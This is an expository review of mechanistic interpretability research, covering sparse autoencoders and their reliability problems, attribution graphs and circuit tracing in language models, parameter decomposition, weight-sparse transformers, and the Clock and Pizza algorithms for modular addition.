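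At the word "degrees" in a weather report, an SAE with 16,000 entries might have 40 active, with a value of 3.1 on an entry for temperature and smaller values on entries for forecasts and units of measurement. A person or a language model names each entry afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Researchers disagree about what an entry is. The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines the strong reading, on which a feature is a direction with a specific function in the model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) more modestly treats an SAE as a set of detectors without known labels.

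### What made the method persuasive

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors and found entries that responded to much narrower subjects, such as DNA sequences and legal language. Because the SAEs were trained only on activations, the researchers could use an entry's effect on the model's output as a separate check on its description.

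In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4, while Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. When Anthropic increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began mentioning the bridge in its answers on any subject. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually identify every feature in a model, which might let them establish, for instance, that the model would never lie.

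### What the loss rewards

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the entries are the parts a model uses. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" by perpendicular directions r and s, each of length 1, and the two always occur together in the data. The activation is then r + s. A dictionary with one entry for each direction rebuilds it with strengths of 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single entry in the direction (r + s)/√2 rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined entry, even if a later neuron depends on red alone, and the mistake would show only on an input such as a red circle, where one occurs without the other.

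This can happen even when the properties don't always occur together. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of three colours and three shapes in every combination. A dictionary can describe these using six entries, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. It can also use nine entries, one for each combination, with only one active at a time, which again lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. A larger dictionary can therefore lower the loss while giving a description less like the model's own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that allowing too few entries to be active causes a similar problem, because the SAE then mixes correlated features.

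In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how many known features SAEs recover. They placed 3,200 made-up features at random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they still accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations.

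In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. Thousands of features built into the data had no entry. A missing entry for angles could therefore simply mean that geometry was rare in the text.

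### Another seed, another dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 entries and was trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the entries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

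Two SAEs shared only 42% of their entries. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each shared 30%.

Shared entries tended to have better descriptions than unshared ones, but some unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description identified the right passages with an accuracy of 0.865. The closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that another run would have found.

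Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local minima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. The choice of design is also part of the problem. They found more overlap after longer training, and SAEs trained with the penalty above were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, had found that more than 90% of entries were shared. However, larger dictionaries overlapped less, and a complete list of features would need a large dictionary.

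An explanation based on sparse autoencoder features can change even when the model, the data and the point in training stay the same. Neurons have an advantage here, because a trained network has one fixed set of them.

### No dictionary size is the right one

Leask and colleagues asked whether some size of dictionary would give a "canonical" list, one that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not divide further. They compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, so the sum counted that information twice.

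Leask and colleagues found that some of the extra entries in the larger dictionaries captured information the smaller ones missed, while others divided up or combined what the smaller ones already had. To look for combinations, they trained another SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's entries. It split an entry for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and such parts often resembled entries in smaller dictionaries.

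This is good evidence that an entry can be divided, but weaker evidence about what the model does. The second SAE is trained with the same kind of loss as the first, and a later neuron in the model could still depend on Einstein as a whole. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

### Controls with random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds learned features should find far fewer in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 entries, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. The scores for these judgements overlapped between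 the trained and randomised versions of the largest model. Scores were near chance in a control that replaced each token's usual vector with fresh random noise.

A likely reason is that even a random network gives the word "degrees" much the same vector each time it occurs. An SAE can find that vector, and the description "the word degrees" can then score well. The description is accurate, but the entry does not result from training. When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each entry, they found that entries in later layers depended less on particular tokens in trained models, but not in random ones. SAEs can therefore pick up something that training produced, but the usual score does not show it.

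*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends well beyond SAEs. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Similarly, a simple classifier using activations from a language model with random weights predicted with some success whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, and describes this as a low bar. The deeper problem, it argues, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. If that is true of dictionaries, one would expect the seed and size results above.

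Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
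| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still allows some learning, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 can get 36% of its squared length from training. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, so learned directions contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs".

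### Reconstruction costs and simpler methods

No SAE of this kind rebuilds the activations exactly, and the model performs worse when it uses the rebuilt version. In 2024, OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, and the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Researchers often compare this damage with that of deleting the activations altogether, which makes it look small. If deletion raised a model's loss from 2 to 10 and the SAE raised it to 2.4, the SAE would have "recovered" 95% of the loss, although a rise from 2 to 2.4 is a severe decline for a language model. Researchers can avoid the damage by adding the error x − x̂ back after they change an entry, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. The model then works normally, but the SAE doesn't explain the part they add back.

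SAEs have also had trouble competing with simpler methods. AxBench, a test from 2025, measures steering, in which a researcher sets an entry to a high value and checks whether the model brings the concept into its answers. Another language model rates how well each answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. SAEs did worse than several simple baselines, and asking the model to mention the concept worked best. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

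Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAEs did badly on AxBench more because their entries were poorly labelled than because the entries themselves were poor. They took posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for entries in Gemma 2 9B's SAEs whose activity matched a tag. For each forum and layer, they kept up to 50 of the best matches. They also set the steering strength separately for each entry, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, SAEs now did about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train models to follow prompts.

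This 2026 result supports the method. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers chose entries only by the texts that activated them, without first testing their effect on the output. For these entries, what activates them matches what they cause. But the researchers picked the best matches from about 131,000 entries, so the result is little evidence about a typical one. Their procedure also requires a list of topics in advance, whereas SAEs were originally attractive because they might find features nobody had thought to look for.

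### Features of the activations or features of the model

The most basic objection to SAEs is that the features they find may not be the ones the model uses, and better training and labels would not answer it. The forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which its computations use. An SAE trained on one layer has information only about the first kind. An earlier post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, raised the same worry because an SAE learns to compress activations, and good compression might reflect the dataset more than the model.

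Two hypothetical models could have the same weights through layer 9 and different weights after it. Suppose later neurons depend on colour alone or shape alone in the first model, and on combinations such as red squares in the second. The models have identical activations at layer 9 on every text, so SAEs trained on those activations from the same seed learn the same dictionary. If a model's features are the ones its later layers use, that dictionary is wrong for at least one of the models.

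The Apollo post also describes a small layer that approximates x². Ten neurons each compute a bent line, ReLU(ax + b), and the output weights add the results. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations affects anything later, and the other nine are by-products of the calculation. An SAE trained on these activations would probably find several directions that looked meaningful, none of them x². A researcher could read the right direction off the output weights here because there is only one output, but a real layer may compute thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons.

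Defenders can answer that a description can be useful without using the model's own units. If the dictionary has entries for red squares and red circles, adding up their effects gives the effect of red. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model is representing something dangerous, but only if the dictionary contains all the relevant entries. The results on seeds and rare features make that doubtful.

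A second reply is that researchers can check entries against later layers after training, as Bricken and colleagues did. This can expose a bad entry, but it can't supply the right one if the dictionary lacks it. In the discussion of the Apollo post, a co-author agreed that the argument is "not a knockdown argument". A commenter added that weights alone are not enough either, because even someone who knows exactly how a classifier separates A from B can't judge its safety without knowing what A and B are, which requires data.

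The features that a model uses may not fit into a single dictionary. Suppose a model represents a thousand cities by fifty properties, such as how cold or how large they are. Some later neurons might depend on the direction for Oslo and others on the direction for cold. The activation can be written as a sum of city directions or as a sum of property directions, but a dictionary that included both at full strength would add up to twice the activation. Whichever set the researcher chose, some later neurons would appear to depend on a confusing mixture of entries.

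The Apollo post proposes capturing information missing from the activations, either by fitting several layers together or by decomposing the weights directly. Transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, are a step in this direction. Researchers have used them to trace a computation from one layer to the next.

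## Tracing one answer through the layers: attribution graphs and circuits

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation and found evidence of both. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are mostly features active on the prompt and whose arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones.

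### Building the graph

MLP layers make this kind of tracing difficult. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own curve σ. The effect of one feature on a later one therefore has no simple formula. Transcoders learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. They avoid this problem because their sparse features can replace the layer's neurons.

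Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic used, a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that those features add at layer ℓ, the predicted output of MLP layer ℓ is

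ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training reduces the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty, much as it does for an SAE. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised error was about 22%. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with transcoder features, and the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts.

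That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the copy to the prompt. They run the original model on the Dallas sentence and record each attention head's attention pattern, how much the normalisation steps rescaled the stream, and the transcoder's error at each layer and token. They then freeze the attention and rescaling at the recorded values and add the errors back in, so the adjusted copy gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. These adjustments also tie the graph to a single prompt. A question about Oakland produces different attention patterns and errors, so it needs a new graph.

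With attention and rescaling frozen, the direct effect of an earlier feature s on the input to a later feature t is linear:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2.0. A "say a capital" feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. If an error term contributes −0.2 and there are no other inputs, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.0. The graph accounts for all of it, although nobody can interpret the error term.

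Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand. In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features strengthen the "Texas" features, the "capital" features strengthen the "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

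### Testing the graph on the original model

The adjusted copy could reach the right answer by a different mechanism from Haiku's, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals.

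In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas question and activated the "California" features from the graph for the Oakland question. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce this result. Features found on one prompt also had the expected effect on another.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected the published examples from the successes, and they write that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

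Some failures come from freezing attention. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows how the letter B reaches the output but not how the model picked out 1945 as the correct answer. Other failures come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the adjusted copy and the original model and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

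The groups also hide differences between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but found none. Boxes with the same label in two graphs can therefore stand for different features.

### Faithfulness and completeness

An attribution graph explains one output. Other researchers look for a circuit that carries out a whole task, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and score it by two measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a standard version of both. Let m be the score the model gives to the correct verb minus the score it gives to the wrong one. The researchers measure m for the whole model M, for the circuit C with everything else held at its average activation, for the rest of the model R with the circuit held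 at its average, and for a model with every component held at its average, written ∅. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

For the sentence beginning "The parents", m might be 4.0 for the whole model, 1.0 with everything at its average, 3.7 with only the circuit working normally, and 1.3 with only the rest working normally. Faithfulness would then be (3.7 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.9, and completeness would be (1.3 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Despite its name, completeness should be low, because a high value means the rest of the model can still do the task without the circuit.

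Suppose two separate groups of neurons can each supply the plural well enough to give m = 4.0. A circuit made of either group alone has a faithfulness of 1. Removing that group leaves m at 4.0, so the circuit's completeness score is also 1, which shows that the circuit left something out. Both measures depend only on the output, so they are weaker than the faithfulness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, under which the intermediate steps must also match.

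### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues used these measures to test whether circuit tracing needs a transcoder or an SAE. Earlier comparisons had often represented an MLP layer by its output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Each entry of that vector mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, which have fixed axes because the curve σ acts on each neuron separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs with similar scores.

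They also changed how they ranked the neurons. The usual method estimates a neuron's importance from several runs at intermediate points between two inputs. Their preferred method, RelP, needs only one backward pass and holds attention and other nonlinear steps fixed, much as an attribution graph does. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, which is close to the number of SAE features needed. The test sentences followed four simple templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", so the result is weak evidence about agreement in ordinary prose. Connections were less sparse than neurons, and keeping faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 of them.

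Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their program identified 257 neurons as important for the question, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The labels are approximate. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

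Changing the activations of each group altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For instance, when "Texas" was suppressed, the model answered with capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron alone switched the answer from the capital to the state.

The replication is good evidence that the two-step route is not specific to Claude or to transcoders. It is weaker evidence that the six groups are the natural parts of the computation, because the researchers already knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found, and they hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons, leaving out 234 others that also affected the answer.

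Whether such a circuit holds for other inputs depends on what its units are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers mostly contain the same components from one input to the next, whereas circuits made of neurons mostly do not. The circuit found also depended heavily on the tracing method. For the same task, circuits found by RelP and by another method shared only 23% of the heads and layers that appeared in either, while the other method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

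Even rewording a task can change the circuit that researchers find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, and each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. More encouragingly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that Gemma 2B uses a very similar circuit for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish, and that in both languages the circuit depends on the same direction for whether the subject is singular or plural.

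### Why several circuits can pass the same tests

Several circuits can pass the same tests for a task, though researchers usually speak of "the" circuit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on every input, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

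Many circuits pass because networks are redundant. If two neurons carry the same information, a circuit can include either one. Many interpretations also pass because an activation has no fixed meaning. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both descriptions are correct, and they can lead to different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

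Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Language models use the same weights for many tasks, so their circuits may also have fewer interpretations, but Méloux and colleagues could not test this by exhaustive search.

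Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. The model's main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. They searched for a circuit that could do this alone, with every other connection set to zero, and then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits scored 100%. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and shared only 96.

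Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally uses several overlapping mechanisms, but their figures also allow a more modest reading. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model scored only 46%, even though it still contained more than nine tenths of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared connections matter a lot, or the second circuit works only when most of the surrounding connections are off. If the latter is true, the search may have found a small network that can do the task but that GPT-2 does not ordinarily use.

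Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It matters more to anyone trying to explain training, because a theory can hardly predict which circuit will form if no test can establish which circuit a finished network has. Either the theory would have to predict something that all the acceptable circuits share, or researchers would need stricter tests.

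### Weights that apply to every prompt

Transcoders offer one way to go beyond single prompts. Part of one feature's effect on another passes directly through the residual stream, and the weight of this connection, V, is the same for every text. V is the dot product of two vectors: the sum of the vectors that the earlier feature writes before the later feature's layer, and the later feature's input vector. A full table of these global weights would describe all such direct connections in the transcoder model.

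Most of the table turns out to be hard to interpret, because millions of features share the stream and nearly all of them have some overlap. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them that never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They reduced it by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features s and t are active together:

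V′ = V × average of a(s)a(t) / average of a(t)

If the features never occur together, V′ is zero. The largest remaining connections made much more sense, but the correction makes V′ depend on the texts used to compute the averages. The correction can also delete real connections. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together, so V′ is zero even though the connection has an important effect.

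The table worked better when restricted to one subject. Among features active in two-digit addition, those for "say a number ending in 5" received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", as expected. These global weights still leave out everything that passes through attention.

### Decomposing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition tries to split the network's own weights into parts, rather than replace its layers with a substitute. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. The method needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tried to reduce both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*.

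The version of 2026 is the first to cover nearly all of a language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, each built from two vectors v and u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which develops a related method, gives a helpful way to read these parts. With input x, the matrix's output is approximately

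g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each part reads the direction v and writes the direction u, as a neuron does, but without a curve σ. The number g indicates whether the part matters at this point in the text. A second network must be trained to predict g, so the weights alone do not explain when a part matters.

A poor decomposition could pass simple tests. For example, it could have a separate part for every text in the training data, with each part reproducing the model's output on its own text and counting as unimportant everywhere else. Each explanation would look perfect, but the decomposition as a whole would be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that removing the unimportant parts in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. During training, a program searches for the combination that changes the output most. This test is much stricter than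 removing everything outside a circuit at once, as Chen and colleagues did.

The requirement matters because it would let researchers combine explanations of single outputs into explanations of larger and larger groups of texts. Suppose the parts in set S₁ explain the answer about Dallas and those in S₂ explain the verb after "The parents". If the requirement holds, a model containing both sets should still handle both sentences.

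Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They obtained about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Some of the parts were in the attention layers, and many of those spanned several heads. With all the parts in place, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When they kept only the parts with some importance at each token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had passed after about 12% of its training.

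The decomposition did not fully meet its own requirement, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts severely damages the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, but they do not know how much robustness would be enough for local explanations to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

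### Training models to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models at OpenAI to be easier to trace. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss.

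One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark.

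Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that an unfamiliar input, a very long list, would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did in both the complete model and the isolated circuit, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few other circuit explanations have passed a test like this, although a shared mistake does not prove that the dense models use the same mechanism.

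Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model shifted towards the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

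A readable circuit for one task does not fully explain what its weights do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Gao and colleagues obtained simpler circuits by changing the training procedure, which is direct evidence that the procedure affects the form circuits take. But they had to search the trained model to find each circuit, and could not have predicted that closing a string would take two neurons and one attention head.

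## Modular addition: a network explained both after training and from training

Researchers have worked out the algorithm a trained network uses for one small task, addition modulo p, and theorists have then derived much of that algorithm from the training set-up.

Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as with hours on a clock. When p is 7, 3 + 5 gives 1. The network receives the two numbers, a and b, as symbols with no built-in size or order, and scores every possible answer c from 0 to p − 1. There are only p² pairs of inputs, and researchers usually train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

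### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. One network, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, answered nearly all of its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those questions right. They called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. For networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table for combining permutations of five objects, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

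The delay before a network generalises has little to do with addition. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. An explanation of why a network generalises late therefore need not explain what the network has learned.

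### The algorithm in a trained network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network had 512 MLP neurons and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the vector for a contains the two coordinates

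cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p)

and the vector for b contains the same for b. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates in pairs and combine the products according to a school identity, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and its counterpart for the sine. This gives the position of a + b on the circle. The output weights then compare that position with each candidate answer c and give it the score

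cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then zero or a multiple of p.

A single frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only just. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
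| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores about 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. With all three frequencies, it scores 3.5 higher. The network for p = 113 had 56 frequencies available and used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, an improvement that would be very unlikely if the account of the algorithm were wrong.

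Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could also see what happened during the long delay before the network could answer new questions. They tested copies saved during training twice, once with only the five frequencies and once without them. For about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually came to use them for the training questions, although the loss on new questions hardly changed. Performance on new questions jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

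*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. It also describes a later explanation of grokking by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. From this explanation, they correctly predicted that a grokked network would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough dataset.

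The progress measures still depend on the finished network, because computing them requires knowing the five frequencies it uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks solve the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the Clock and found another, the Pizza, in transformers whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. These networks also place numbers on circles, but they average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The score becomes

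|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Modulo 7 with k = 1, it is 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 1 + 4. A second frequency can make up for this, since with k = 2 the factor for 1 + 4 is 0.90. One Pizza network got 33% of answers right when the researchers kept a single circle, and 91% with three. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

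Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention ranging from constant to normal. Along this range, the learned algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of networks with two to four layers had nearly perfect circles. The threshold for a nearly perfect circle was strict, so some of the rest may have had slightly distorted circles, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. An explanation that holds in detail for one trained network can therefore fail for another with a modestly different design.

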